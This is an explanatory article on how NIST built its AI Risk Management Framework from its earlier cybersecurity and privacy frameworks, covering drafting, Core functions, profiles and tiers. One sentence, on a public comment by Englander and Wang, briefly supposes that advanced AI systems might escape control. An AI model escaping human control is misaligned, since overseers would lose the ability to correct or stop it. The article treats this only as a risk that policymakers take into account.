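# How NIST's Cybersecurity and Privacy Frameworks shaped its AI Risk Management Framework

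## The two earlier frameworks and the drafting method NIST reused

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 in January 2023. It is for organisations of any size or sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems, and it consists largely of results for them to aim at. NIST had already written two guides of this kind, the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) of 2014 and the Privacy Framework of 2020. In 2021, the agency announced that it would draft the AI framework the way it had drafted those two, and a few months later it proposed a structure similar to theirs.

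### Why a measurement agency writes risk guides

Congress founded NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to keep the country's weights and measures. Its laboratories still do that kind of work, from official time to reference materials. It is not a regulator: it cannot order a private company to secure its network or fine one that fails to. What it has is technical staff and a reputation for even-handedness, and it uses both to bring together organisations that would not otherwise agree on a text. NIST describes its information technology laboratory as a "neutral convener of organizations with disparate views" on "SI matters". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the wording for AI that the agency took up after an executive order of 29 September 2026.)

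NIST's lack of enforcement power helps it bring companies together. A company that discusses its weak spots at a NIST workshop is not talking to the body that would punish it, although whatever it submits in writing becomes public. The same lack of power means that nobody has to use the resulting guide, at least until a law or contract gives it some legal weight.

The CSF began as a substitute for legislation. In 2012 the Senate twice blocked a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, which includes power grids, water systems, banks and other essential services. President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. A president cannot create new duties for private companies without a statute, so Obama directed NIST to lead the development of a framework that infrastructure owners could adopt voluntarily. He asked for a "prioritized, flexible, repeatable, performance-based,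 and cost-effective approach", required a public comment process, and allowed one year. NIST published a request for information within two weeks, held five workshops around the country between April and November, released a preliminary version in October, and issued version 1.0 on 12 February 2014. That December, Congress gave NIST a standing statutory role in developing such voluntary guidance through the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014.

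NIST began the Privacy Framework without a presidential order. It announced the project in September 2018, four months after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and published version 1.0 in January 2020. NIST wrote a separate guide because good security does not guarantee privacy. Its example was a smart electricity meter, which can work exactly as intended, without any breach, and still give the utility such a detailed record of a household's habits that the people living there feel watched. The CSF offered little help with this type of harm because it involves no security incident. NIST kept the CSF's structure so that organisations could use the two guides together, and again used a request for information, workshops and public drafts to develop the framework.

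Both frameworks have the same three components. The Core lists desired outcomes, arranged as functions, categories and subcategories. A Profile selects or describes Core outcomes for one organisation, sector or use, often comparing the present state with a target. Implementation Tiers describe, on a graded scale, how developed an organisation's risk management is. NIST kept the Core and Profiles in the AI RMF but left the tiers out of the final text.

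The AI RMF is often confused with NIST's older Risk Management Framework, a procedure that US federal agencies have to follow for information systems. The owner of a system grades it by how much damage a breach would do, selects controls (specific safeguards) from a NIST catalogue, puts them in place, has them assessed, and then asks a senior official to authorise the system to operate. NIST later widened the procedure to cover privacy as well as security; the trade publication PubKGroup described the new provisions as centred on protecting personally identifiable information. The AI RMF has no authorisation step or catalogue of controls. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the older procedure in an appendix, alongside the CSF and the Privacy Framework, as outside guidance that organisations may draw on for security and privacy risks.

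### Congress's instruction and the request of July 2021

The legal basis for the AI RMF is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act. In section 5301 Congress gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI systems, so NIST could not have made the framework binding without a different statute. Congress also told the agency to update it periodically, working with other public and private organisations. The framework had to provide common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability, safety, privacy and bias, and to "incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices", a phrase also found in Obama's 2013 order. It could not require the use of particular technology products.

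NIST began the drafting with a request for information in the Federal Register (2021) on 29 July 2021, with an initial deadline of 19 August. It defined managing AI risk as identifying, assessing, responding to and communicating it, and listed avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring and accepting a risk as possible responses. These are ordinary terms in corporate risk management, not specific to AI. Among other things, NIST asked how organisations currently handle AI risk alongside cybersecurity, privacy and safety, and which existing frameworks had the attributes it was looking for.

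NIST tied the new framework to the old ones under the first of eight such attributes, where it wrote that it would "model its approach" on the "open, transparent, and collaborative approaches" behind the CSF and the Privacy Framework. This was a commitment about procedure, covering who could take part and how. NIST left open whether the AI RMF would have a Core, functions, or anything else that a CSF user would recognise.

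A second similarity is only in wording. In the request, NIST promised a "prioritized, flexible, risk-based, outcome-focused, and cost-effective approach", and three of those five terms also appear in Obama's 2013 order. NIST did not cite the order as their source, and after eight years of working with the CSF, it may simply have been using its usual language.

By October 2021 NIST had counted 106 responses. Some of the larger ones pressed for continuity. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte encouraged NIST to "leverage principles already incorporated into other frameworks", and named the CSF, the Privacy Framework and a framework for company-wide risk from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, which writes guidance on internal control. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies,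 also asked NIST to build on the CSF. Their positions suggest a commercial motive, though that does not make the request a bad one. A company that had already organised its security work around the CSF would find a similarly structured guide cheaper to adopt, and a consulting firm could sell advice on it using skills it already had.

Other respondents raised issues that had no obvious place in the older frameworks. NASA wanted cloud providers not to use customers' data to improve their own products unless the customer opted in, and it raised the issue of fair pay for people who label training data. Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor, offered its own governance process as a model and argued that "unique aspects of AI systems" make risk harder to assess.

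In their response, Englander and Wang addressed the drafting method. They argued that NIST had to bring in AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems might escape control or cause large-scale harm. Anyone can answer a public call for comments, but the call mostly reaches organisations that already watch the Federal Register, and after two frameworks NIST's regular correspondents were security and privacy professionals. This had not been much of a problem for the CSF, because those professionals knew the subject, but much of the knowledge about AI risk was held by people in other fields.

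### From concept paper to version 1.0

NIST held the first workshop on 19–21 October 2021 and published its eight-page *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* on 13 December. In the paper, NIST proposed a Core, Profiles and Implementation Tiers, and described this structure and the intended definitions as "similar to the structure used in" the CSF and the Privacy Framework. It added that the new Core, like the earlier ones, was not a checklist. This passage is the best evidence that NIST reused the earlier frameworks' structure as well as their drafting procedure, because the agency made the comparison itself, in a proposal, before any full draft existed.

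NIST asked reviewers six questions about the proposal, with answers due by 25 January 2022. One was whether a structure of Core, Profiles and Tiers would let users manage AI risks appropriately. NIST later dropped the tiers, which suggests that it was open to changing the structure. The proposed functions were also new: Map, Measure, Manage and Govern, where the CSF at the time had Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover.

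In a passage that AI safety researchers would have welcomed, the concept paper also mentions "catastrophic risks to society" and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment here means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. NIST credited the paper as a whole to the responses and the workshop discussions, but did not trace this passage to Englander and Wang or to anyone else, so we can say only that their concern appeared in the text within five months of the request.

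NIST announced the first full draft on 17 March 2022 and the second on 18 August, and asked for comments on each. It held two more workshops, in March and October. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page dates the release of version 1.0 to 26 January 2023, a little over three weeks after Congress's two-year deadline. According to the overview at NIST's online AI Resource Center, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework*, the work took 18 months and drew contributions from more than 240 organisations across industry, universities, civil society and government. The CSF had taken about a year from request to final text, and the Privacy Framework about fourteen months.

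NIST followed nearly the same sequence as in 2013: a request for information, workshops, a public draft and a final text. For AI it added a concept paper and a second full draft, which gave outsiders more chances to object. It also published the comments it received, so readers can compare what people asked for with what they got. The figure of 240 organisations is harder to interpret because it counts every participant, whether or not NIST adopted any of their suggestions.

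### What the attributes promise

In Appendix D of version 1.0, NIST listed the attributes that had guided the drafting and stated that they "have remained intact" since work began. Their substance was almost unchanged, but their number rose from eight in the request and the concept paper to ten in the final text, mainly because NIST split two long entries and regrouped the pieces.

| Request, July 2021 | Appendix D, January 2023 | Difference |
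|---|---|---|
| 1. Consensus-driven, open, transparent | 2 | NIST no longer names the CSF and Privacy Framework as models |
| 2. Common definitions | 4 | NIST adds metrics, and drops its explicit call to define trust |
| 3. Plain language | 3 | Intended readers now include officials and heads of non-governmental organisations |
| 4. Adaptable to many organisations, technologies and sectors | 6 | Shorter, same sense |
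| 5. Risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, non-prescriptive | 1 and 7 | Two entries; "resource-efficient" and "pro-innovation" are new |
| 6. Usable within an organisation's wider risk management | 5 | Now also covers consistency with other approaches to AI risk |
| 7. Consistent with other approaches, aware of existing standards, law- and regulation-agnostic | 5, 8 and 9 | Three entries |
| 8. A living document | 10 | NIST drops its warning that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be ready for a first version |

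"Pro-innovation" is not entirely new, since the request already gave fostering innovation as one reason for a voluntary catalogue. The reference to the earlier frameworks is missing because it was a promise about how NIST would proceed, and by 2023 that promise had served its purpose. Four of the terms need explaining because the rest of the design depends on them.

NIST's "consensus-driven" attribute would be more plainly described as wide consultation. It gives all stakeholders only "the opportunity to contribute". Agency staff read the comments, discuss them in public and then decide on the wording. In US standards policy, by contrast, consensus means general agreement, short of unanimity, reached through a procedure that takes objections into account. Bodies that write formal technical standards usually have voting members and an appeals process.

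An "outcome-focused" framework describes the results an organisation should achieve and lets it choose how to achieve them. One of the sample categories in the concept paper is "The likelihood of events and their consequences are assessed." A hospital could meet that with a panel of clinicians and a bank with a statistical model. A control would instead specify the safeguard, such as a particular test before each release. Outcomes go out of date more slowly than techniques, so a framework built on them should last longer. However, two organisations can report the same outcome after doing very different amounts of work.

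"Non-prescriptive" means that an organisation need not adopt any particular part of the catalogue. NIST offers outcomes and approaches in place of "one-size-fits-all requirements". It does not supply a template for Profiles or set a risk tolerance, which is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims. An organisation with a high tolerance can therefore follow the framework conscientiously and still deploy a system that a more cautious one would reject.

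"Law- and regulation-agnostic" means that NIST did not write the framework around any one legal regime, so a company can use the same text in Texas and in France. Organisations must still obey the law, and NIST tells them to follow existing regulations on risk in their field and to define their own reasonable risk tolerance only where no established guidelines exist.

### A revision ordered from above

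The attributes also include regular updating through the same open process. In the opening pages of AI RMF 1.0, NIST said it expected a review "with formal input from the AI community" no later than 2028. The update to CSF 2.0 shows what such a review can look like. NIST published a request for information in February 2022, a concept paper in January 2023, a full draft in August 2023 and the final text in February 2024.

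The AI RMF has so far taken a different route. On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 policy actions. According to a NIST slide presentation (2026), over 25 of them name the agency. One is to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

Some of the affected wording is easy to find. In version 1.0, Appendix A lists experts in "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" among the people who take part in designing an AI system, and Appendix C recommends demographically diverse teams. References to climate change are harder to identify. Appendix B has an entry on the computation used to develop AI and its effect on "the environment and planet", which an editor might or might not count. Misinformation is mostly covered in the Generative AI Profile, a companion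 document of July 2024. NIST could satisfy a narrow reading of the instruction by deleting a few phrases from the framework, but a broad reading would also require it to reconsider its treatment of harmful bias, which it made part of one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

The Action Plan breached the consensus method by fixing content before any consultation on the change. Obama's order for the CSF had set only a purpose, a deadline and some general qualities, leaving the content to the workshops. Still, NIST belongs to an executive department, and the CSF began with a president's order. The 2023 text was not free of politics either. When NIST launched it, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves said he hoped it would advance "civil rights, civil liberties and equity for all". An elected government may want different emphases from its predecessor's, and commenters never had a veto. But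 people join an open process expecting arguments to settle the wording, and since July 2025 they have had reason to doubt that for these three subjects. Congress's instruction to update the framework in collaboration with public and private organisations still stands, and NIST could meet it by putting a revised draft out for comment.

As of 5 December 2026, NIST has not released a revised AI RMF, and the January 2023 text remains current. NIST listed a revision among the work ahead in slides dated 27 March 2026. By August it had posted a notice above its *Executive Summary* of the framework that a revised version was "in progress", but it gave no date and did not mention a comment period. NIST has continued to build on the existing framework, publishing a concept note in April 2026 for a new Profile on AI in critical infrastructure, the field for which it wrote the CSF.

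## The core of functions, categories and subcategories

Most of the substance of NIST's three frameworks is in their Cores. A Core divides a large aim, such as managing the risks of AI, into outcomes small enough for one team to work on and report.

### One outcome and the levels above it

Measure 2.11 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is a subcategory, the smallest unit of the Core, and concerns fairness and bias. An organisation that adopts it tests its system for unfair results and documents the findings. NIST does not name a fairness metric or set a pass mark.

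Measure 2.11 and twelve other subcategories make up the category Measure 2, "AI systems are evaluated for trustworthy characteristics." Most of the others cover different qualities of the system, so a team that finds its model fair still has to check whether it is safe. The category belongs to the Measure function, the top level, which covers all the analysis, testing and monitoring of risks. The functions are also linked. Measure 2.11 refers back to the bias that the organisation identified under Map, so a bias missed there can go unmeasured. The results of Measure 2.11 feed into Manage 1.2, where the organisation decides which risks to treat first.

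The levels suit different readers. A board can discuss whether the company spends enough on the Measure function, while a testing team needs a specific subcategory, such as Measure 2.11. This use goes back to the first version of the CSF, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014), whose Core was meant to help executives and technical staff talk about the same outcomes.

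The 2014 Core also had a fourth element, the "informative references" that NIST printed beside each subcategory. These were sections of existing standards that illustrated one way to achieve it, so an engineer could go straight from "Data-at-rest is protected" (meaning stored data) to a clause on how to protect it. NIST moved these references to an online repository for the Privacy Framework and put its suggested actions for the AI RMF in a separate Playbook. It would have had less to print for AI anyway, since NIST acknowledged in version 1.0 a "current lack of consensus" on robust ways to measure AI risk.

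The counts below come from the Core tables of the three original versions.

| | CSF 1.0 (2014) | Privacy Framework 1.0 (2020) | AI RMF 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Categories | 22 | 18 | 19 |
| Subcategories | 98 | 100 | 72 |
| Subcategories in each function | Identify 24, Protect 35, Detect 18, Respond 15, Recover 6 | Identify 21, Govern 20, Control 19, Communicate 10, Protect 30 | Govern 19, Map 18, Measure 22, Manage 13 |

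Protect is the largest function in both older frameworks, and Measure is the largest in the AI RMF. The AI RMF has fewer subcategories in total, but many of them are longer, so the count understates the work involved. Map 1.1, for example, covers a system's purposes, users, applicable laws, possible effects, underlying assumptions and test metrics.

### Harm without a breach

The CSF's five functions follow the course of an attack or failure. An organisation finds out what it has (Identify), puts safeguards around it (Protect), notices when something goes wrong (Detect), contains the damage (Respond) and restores service (Recover). In 2014 NIST wrote that the functions "align with existing methodologies for incident management", though it intended organisations to carry them out concurrently. This arrangement suits a system that works properly until an event disrupts it.

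The Privacy Framework (NIST, 2020) shows cybersecurity risks and privacy risks as two overlapping circles. Cybersecurity risks arise when data or systems lose their confidentiality, integrity or availability, while privacy risks arise from data processing at any point between collection and disposal. A stolen customer file belongs in the overlap, and a smart meter that raises privacy concerns without a breach belongs in the privacy circle alone. The framework also includes privacy risks in cases where nobody can be identified, such as smart-city technology that influences how people move through a town.

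The harms on NIST's list range from embarrassment and stigma to discrimination, economic loss and physical injury. They fall first on individuals, and then on the organisation if customers leave or it has to pay the costs of breaking the law. NIST used the organisation's losses to argue that managers should treat privacy like any other business risk. This argument is weak where the people harmed are not customers and no law applies, because the organisation may lose very little.

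NIST created two functions, Control and Communicate, to deal with these harms. Under Control, an organisation makes sure, for example, that it can delete data and limits the inferences its processing allows about people's behaviour. Under Communicate, it tells people how it uses their data and hears their concerns. An early comparison table, NIST's *Privacy Framework Discussion Draft Core Comparison*, lists "None" as the CSF equivalent for Control's categories.

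Deciding how much security to keep was harder, and in June 2019 NIST offered reviewers two versions. The *Proposed Integrated Core* (2019) kept Protect and Respond, while the *Proposed Separated Core* (2019) dropped both and left data security to the CSF. In the final text, NIST kept Protect and referred users to the CSF for Detect, Respond and Recover. It still placed response and recovery plans under Protect, and remedies for individuals, such as credit monitoring, under Communicate.

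Both June drafts also had a new Govern function, which covered an organisation's privacy values, legal duties and risk tolerance separately from the inventory of its data. NIST moved governance and risk management strategy there from Identify, where the CSF had them as categories. It also moved staff training from Protect and added a category for monitoring. NIST attributed the revisions to feedback on an April 2019 draft.

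In the published Core of the Privacy Framework, NIST (2020) marked the entries that were identical to the CSF's or adapted from them, so a reader can trace the borrowing line by line. The AI RMF Core has no such marks, so the evidence that it drew on the earlier frameworks is NIST's statement in the concept paper that the structure was similar, along with any similarities in wording.

### Risk management steps in place of incident stages

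NIST kept the three levels for AI but changed what the functions represented. In the concept paper, NIST wrote that their purpose was to "establish the context and enumerate, assess, treat, monitor, review, and report risk". This resembles the process in ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization for managing any kind of risk. NIST cited the standard's clause on risk identification for Map and its clause on risk analysis for Measure. It cited no clause for Manage, though choosing how to treat a risk is just as common a step in risk management. The 2014 CSF also mentioned ISO 31000, but only as one of several processes that organisations could use alongside the CSF.

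The change matters at the start of a project, because by the end of Map an organisation should know enough about a system and its setting to make an initial decision on whether to build or deploy it. Under Manage 1.1 it decides again after testing, and under Manage 2.1 it considers alternatives that do not use AI. A company using the CSF usually takes its network as given and protects it, but an AI system can itself be the source of the harm, so one way to manage the risk is not to build it.

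Response and recovery lost their own functions. In the 2014 CSF they account for 21 of 98 subcategories. In the AI RMF, NIST put them under Manage, where three of the 72 subcategories mention recovery:

- Manage 2.3 covers risks that were unknown until they appeared.
- Manage 4.1 includes incident response and recovery in the plan for monitoring a deployed system.
- Manage 4.3 covers tracking incidents and errors, recovering from them, and telling the people affected.

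Manage 2.4 adds the ability to disengage or deactivate a system whose behavior is inconsistent with its intended use. This gives a company little guidance during an incident, and the CSF is more detailed.

In the concept paper, NIST's sample categories for Measure included "The effectiveness of existing security controls is evaluated." In the final text, Measure 1.2 refers to the "effectiveness of existing controls", without the word "security". The earlier wording probably came from the CSF, though NIST did not explain its origin or why it changed. The edit brought the outcome into line with the wider range of harms, since a security control can keep an intruder away from a lending model but cannot stop the model from treating applicants unfairly.

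NIST also moved Govern, which the concept paper had listed last, after Map, Measure and Manage. NIST conceded there that governance could come first, but it wanted to stress that governance is a "continual requirement" over a system's whole life, because it worried that organisations would govern well at the beginning and then let the effort lapse. Version 1.0 lists Govern first and describes it as a cross-cutting function "infused throughout" the other three. NIST expects most users to put governance in place and then begin with Map. Both texts treat governance as continuous work, but the final order has the advantage of matching this sequence.

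### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

Most of the CSF's entries describe what an organisation does to protect its systems. For AI, NIST also needed to describe what makes a system trustworthy, so it listed seven characteristics. Validity and reliability are the base for the others, while accountability and transparency relate to all of them. Each characteristic has a subcategory under Measure 2.

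| Characteristic | Meaning, in brief | Subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Meets the needs of its intended use and keeps performing without failure | Measure 2.5 |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Measure 2.6 |
| Secure and resilient | Resists unauthorised access and withstands unexpected events | Measure 2.7 |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results | Measure 2.8 |
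| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means | Measure 2.9 |
| Privacy-enhanced | Safeguards autonomy, identity and dignity | Measure 2.10 |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses discrimination and unequal treatment | Measure 2.11 |

Security and privacy, the main subjects of the two older frameworks, each get a single subcategory in the AI RMF, Measure 2.7 for security and Measure 2.10 for privacy. NIST could be brief about security because it refers readers to the CSF for detailed guidance.

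The characteristics can conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy may make a model less accurate, which can affect whether its decisions are fair. A more accurate model may also be harder to interpret. NIST wrote that analysis can reveal such trade-offs but cannot settle them, since the answer depends on the values at stake. It asks organisations to resolve them openly and be able to justify the result.

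The revision that the White House called for in 2025 could change the Core itself. The heading of Govern 3 includes "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility," so removing that phrase would mean rewriting a category. Measure 2.12, which falls outside the seven characteristics, covers the environmental impact of training and running AI models.

### Three problems with one credit-scoring model

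The Cores address different kinds of problems. Suppose, for example, that a bank uses an AI model to score loan applicants and three things go wrong.

First, thieves copy the applicants' data. The CSF covers every stage of the incident. The bank should have listed the database, protected it, noticed the intrusion, contained it and restored normal service. The Privacy Framework adds duties towards the applicants, including notice of the breach.

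Second, the bank lawfully uses payment records as an input, and the model gives lower scores to people who have paid for debt counselling. Some customers hear about this and stop seeking help. There has been no break-in and every system is running normally, so the security team has nothing to detect under the CSF. Under the Privacy Framework's Identify function, the bank would look for "problematic data actions" of this kind before launch. It could then use Control to limit what the model infers and Communicate to tell applicants about the practice.

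Third, the local economy changes. The bank trained the model when most borrowers had steady wages, but many now have irregular income. The model rejects a growing number of applicants who would have repaid, and they are concentrated in a few communities. The Privacy Framework helps somewhat, since one of its 2020 subcategories is to evaluate the inputs and outputs of data analysis for bias, and its Govern function includes re-evaluating risk when circumstances change. Under the AI RMF, which addresses the problem more directly, the bank would monitor the model in production, test the scores for fairness, give applicants a way to appeal, and withdraw the model if necessary.

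| Problem | CSF 1.0 | Privacy Framework 1.0 | AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | All five functions | Protect, Communicate | Measure (2.7, 2.10), Manage (4.3) |
| Harm from lawful data use | None | Identify, Control, Communicate | Map (5.1), Measure (2.10), Manage (1.3) |
| Scores that become unfair | None | Identify and Govern, in part | Measure (2.4, 2.11, 3.3), Manage (2.4) |

The AI RMF has an entry for every row, but it does not replace the other two frameworks. Its entry for the theft covers evaluating the bank's security, but the details are in the CSF. The bank also has to look for each problem itself. If it never compares scores between communities, it can monitor the model every day and still miss the third problem.

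### Later versions: CSF 2.0 and the draft Privacy Framework 1.1

The CSF was the last of the three to get a Govern function. NIST (2023) proposed it in the concept paper for CSF 2.0, a week before releasing the AI RMF, and kept it in the final text of 2024. That version has six functions, 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Govern is the largest, with 31 subcategories. NIST formed part of it from material previously under Identify, as it had done for the Privacy Framework in 2019.

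Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Takeaways from Proposed Changes to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2023) describes the CSF's new function as "consistent with" those in the Privacy Framework and the draft AI RMF. That doesn't establish that the CSF borrowed the function from these later frameworks. The law firm Constangy's *Information Security Standards* places the change in a wider trend, with many recent laws and regulations also stressing governance. It reports that NIST hoped the change would bring security work closer to the rest of an organisation's risk management.

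NIST has said that CSF 2.0 influenced its revision of the Privacy Framework. It published a draft of version 1.1 on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 13 June. Anderson, Gilbert and Grayson (2025), in *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*, wrote that the draft was meant to address current privacy risks, realign with CSF 2.0 and make the framework easier to use. The draft still has five functions, now with 20 categories. Govern grew from four categories to seven, partly because NIST moved the management of outside data partners there from Identify, much as it had done with supply chains in CSF 2.0. Biometric Update's *NIST updates privacy framework to better align with new cybersecurity framework* (2025) reported that Julie Chua, who directs NIST's Applied Cybersecurity Division, called the update "modest but significant".

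The draft also has a new section on AI. Anderson and colleagues describe models trained on data that people never agreed to share, systems that estimate personal attributes, and attacks that reconstruct training data or reveal whose records were in it. They also warn that a remedy for one risk can create another. For example, a company can protect privacy by training a model on artificial records, generated with mathematical limits on what they reveal about any real person, but generating records this way may distort the data and introduce bias. For AI risks beyond privacy, they refer readers to the AI RMF.

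In the Core, however, NIST withdrew the subcategory on evaluating data analysis for bias, to keep the outcomes "technology-neutral". This reason is not entirely convincing, because the 2020 wording did not mention AI and a simple statistical scorecard can also be biased. If the deletion stands, the bank in the example would lose the only Privacy Framework outcome that mentions bias and would have to rely more on the AI RMF.

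NIST originally expected to finish version 1.1 in 2025. In a Data Privacy Week post, NIST (2026) wrote that it had reviewed every comment and that the final version was "coming soon in 2026". It had still not appeared by 5 November 2026, according to *NIST Privacy Framework 1.1*, a guide by the software vendor Centraleyes. The 2020 text, with its bias check, remains the current version until NIST publishes the new one.

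## Profiles, tiers and crosswalks

The AI RMF has 72 subcategories, and NIST does not rank them. An organisation has to decide which ones apply to its system, assess its progress on each, and plan what to do next. It records the results in a Profile.

### From a list of outcomes to a plan

NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), a chapter of version 1.0, describes how an organisation can use profiles. The organisation chooses the outcomes that suit its goals, legal duties and resources. It writes a Current Profile of what it does about each outcome today and a Target Profile of what it wants to achieve. It then compares the two to find the gaps, ranks them, and plans the work, including the staff and money required.

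Very little of this was new. The 2014 CSF already had Current and Target Profiles, and some of the wording is nearly identical. NIST prescribed no template in either text, "allowing for flexibility in implementation", and let users rank gaps by their own needs and risk management processes. However, the 2014 CSF also set out seven numbered steps, with a risk assessment between the Current Profile and the Target Profile. The AI RMF has no such list, and users assess risk under Map and Measure.

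For example, a hypothetical employer buys an AI tool to score job applications. One of the outcomes it chooses is Manage 4.3, which covers incidents and errors. The employer divides this subcategory into three parts and fills in a row for each.

| Part of Manage 4.3 | Current Profile | Target Profile | Priority of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track incidents and errors | Complaints stay in individual recruiters' inboxes | One log, with a written definition of an incident | 1 |
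| Respond and recover | The vendor repairs faults while recruiters go on using the scores | The employer can suspend scoring the same day and rescore applications after a repair | 2 |
| Tell the people affected | Rejected applicants hear nothing | The employer writes to them within ten working days and offers a review by a recruiter | 3 |

Suppose a software update makes the tool misread two-column CVs, so it misses each candidate's latest job. Over three weeks, it scores 140 people too low. Under the current arrangements, a few of them complain to different recruiters and nobody connects the complaints. With a shared log, someone could notice the pattern, suspend the scores and work out whom to contact.

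The employer put the log first because it cannot notify people it has not identified. An employer with a legal duty to notify applicants might start with notification instead, and NIST has no rule against either order. NIST does not set the ten-day deadline either, so an organisation can close a gap by lowering its target, and a reader who sees only the finished Profile may not notice.

The poor Current Profile in the example is realistic. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) cites research on large companies in 2022. In that research, 76% of the companies reported making commitments on AI ethics, employing ethics staff or discussing the subject publicly, but only 2% reported keeping an incident log.

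The employer also depends on its vendor, which may learn of a fault first. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, lists areas for future work, including clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers and users. For now, an employer would have to settle this in its contract with the vendor.

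### The kinds of profile and the ones NIST has written

In the AI RMF, NIST calls Current and Target Profiles temporal profiles. NIST also describes use-case profiles, for a particular setting, and cross-sectoral profiles, for risks or activities that many sectors share. The two main kinds in CSF 2.0 are Organizational Profiles, which describe one organisation's current or target state, and Community Profiles, which set priorities for a group with common concerns. NIST (2026) released a second draft of a Community Profile for semiconductor manufacturers on 2 December.

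| AI RMF profile | What it covers | Closest equivalent in CSF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Use-case | One setting or application, such as hiring or fair housing | Organizational or Community Profile, depending on who writes it |
| Temporal | The current or target state of risk management | Organizational Profile |
| Cross-sectoral | Shared risks or activities, such as using large language models or buying cloud services | Community Profile on a shared technology |

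The AI RMF's kinds of profile overlap. The employer's table is both a use-case profile for hiring and a pair of temporal profiles. The overlap does no harm inside one company, but NIST also wants users to compare their approaches with those of others, which is harder when everyone chooses a different layout. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, offers a downloadable template.

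NIST published its first AI RMF profile, for generative AI, on 26 July 2024. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues wrote it as a cross-sectoral profile under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts twelve risk areas in the profile that generative AI creates or makes worse, and more than two hundred suggested actions. The risks include "confabulation", when a model confidently presents false content, threats to intellectual property, and easier access to information about chemical or biological weapons.

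The suggested actions make this profile much more specific than the Core. NIST sorts them by subcategory and links each one to the risks it addresses. Under Manage 4.3, for example, NIST suggests keeping a record of errors and near misses, and checking after an incident whether staff followed the response procedure. The employer could copy both actions into its Target Profile even if its scoring tool were not generative. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the profile is voluntary guidance and did not need the order to stay in use.

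The next profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, is at a much earlier stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026) outlined it in *Concept Note* on 7 April. Their examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks, systems that monitor a plant, and robots with fail-safe controllers. An operator would use the profile to choose risk management practices and then tell its developers and suppliers what it requires of an AI system. In effect, a Target Profile would become part of a purchasing specification.

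Sheh and Stanley list requirements that would rarely apply to an office hiring tool, such as working with old equipment and failing gradually instead of all at once. They also want the profile to address the need for deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. Many AI models are not deterministic, so the profile will have to specify when an operator can put safeguards around such a model and when to choose another technique.

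NIST has since invited people from all infrastructure sectors to join a mailing list and a community of interest, which will give feedback as the work proceeds. The concept note appears to be the latest text of the profile. It does not yet contain outcomes, priorities or suggested actions that an operator could apply.

### What happened to the tiers

The CSF has four Implementation Tiers, which run from Partial through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Adaptive. An organisation at the Partial tier mostly reacts to events, while one at the Adaptive tier keeps adjusting its practices in response to experience and new threats. The Privacy Framework has the same four tiers. In 2014 NIST wrote that the tiers were not maturity levels, because an organisation need not aim for the top one if the cost exceeds the benefit.

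The tiers that NIST proposed for AI in its December 2021 concept paper had a somewhat different emphasis. They were meant to help organisations decide whether their processes and resources were sufficient to manage their AI risks and achieve the outcomes in their Profiles. These resources included engineering tools and engineers with the right AI expertise. For example, an organisation with an ambitious Target Profile but nobody able to test a model could have used the tiers to identify that gap.

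NIST left the tiers out of the first full draft in March 2022 and invited comments on them. Version 1.0 also omitted them, without explanation. Dotan and colleagues, whose testers included members of the AI RMF team, still wrote that "one could wonder why" the framework had no maturity model when NIST had used maturity language for cybersecurity and privacy.

NIST may have left tiers out of the AI RMF because it saw no consensus on how to measure AI risk and did not want to suggest more precision than it had. But tiers grade how an organisation manages risk, which it can assess even when it cannot measure the risk itself. NIST may also have worried that customers would treat a tier as a rating, although they could do the same with the CSF's tiers.

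Dotan and colleagues set out to supply the missing maturity model, without the fixed paths found in some existing ones. Microsoft's model, for example, puts support from senior management at the last stage, but in a small company the founder often starts the work. Other models expect written policy to come before practice. One start-up told the researchers it feared a low score because it had not written down processes it already followed.

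Their model is a questionnaire of 60 statements in nine topics, which together cover every AI RMF subcategory. Each statement describes something an outsider could check. "Our AI systems are fair" would not qualify, but a statement that the company regularly evaluates bias and documents the results does. The scoring works as follows:

- The evaluator selects the statements for the system's stage: planning and design, data collection and model building, or deployment. A company still designing a tool does not lose points for having no plan to monitor it in use.
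- The evaluator scores each relevant statement and records the evidence. For a quicker assessment, they can score only the nine topics, giving a higher score the more of the individual statements the company covers.
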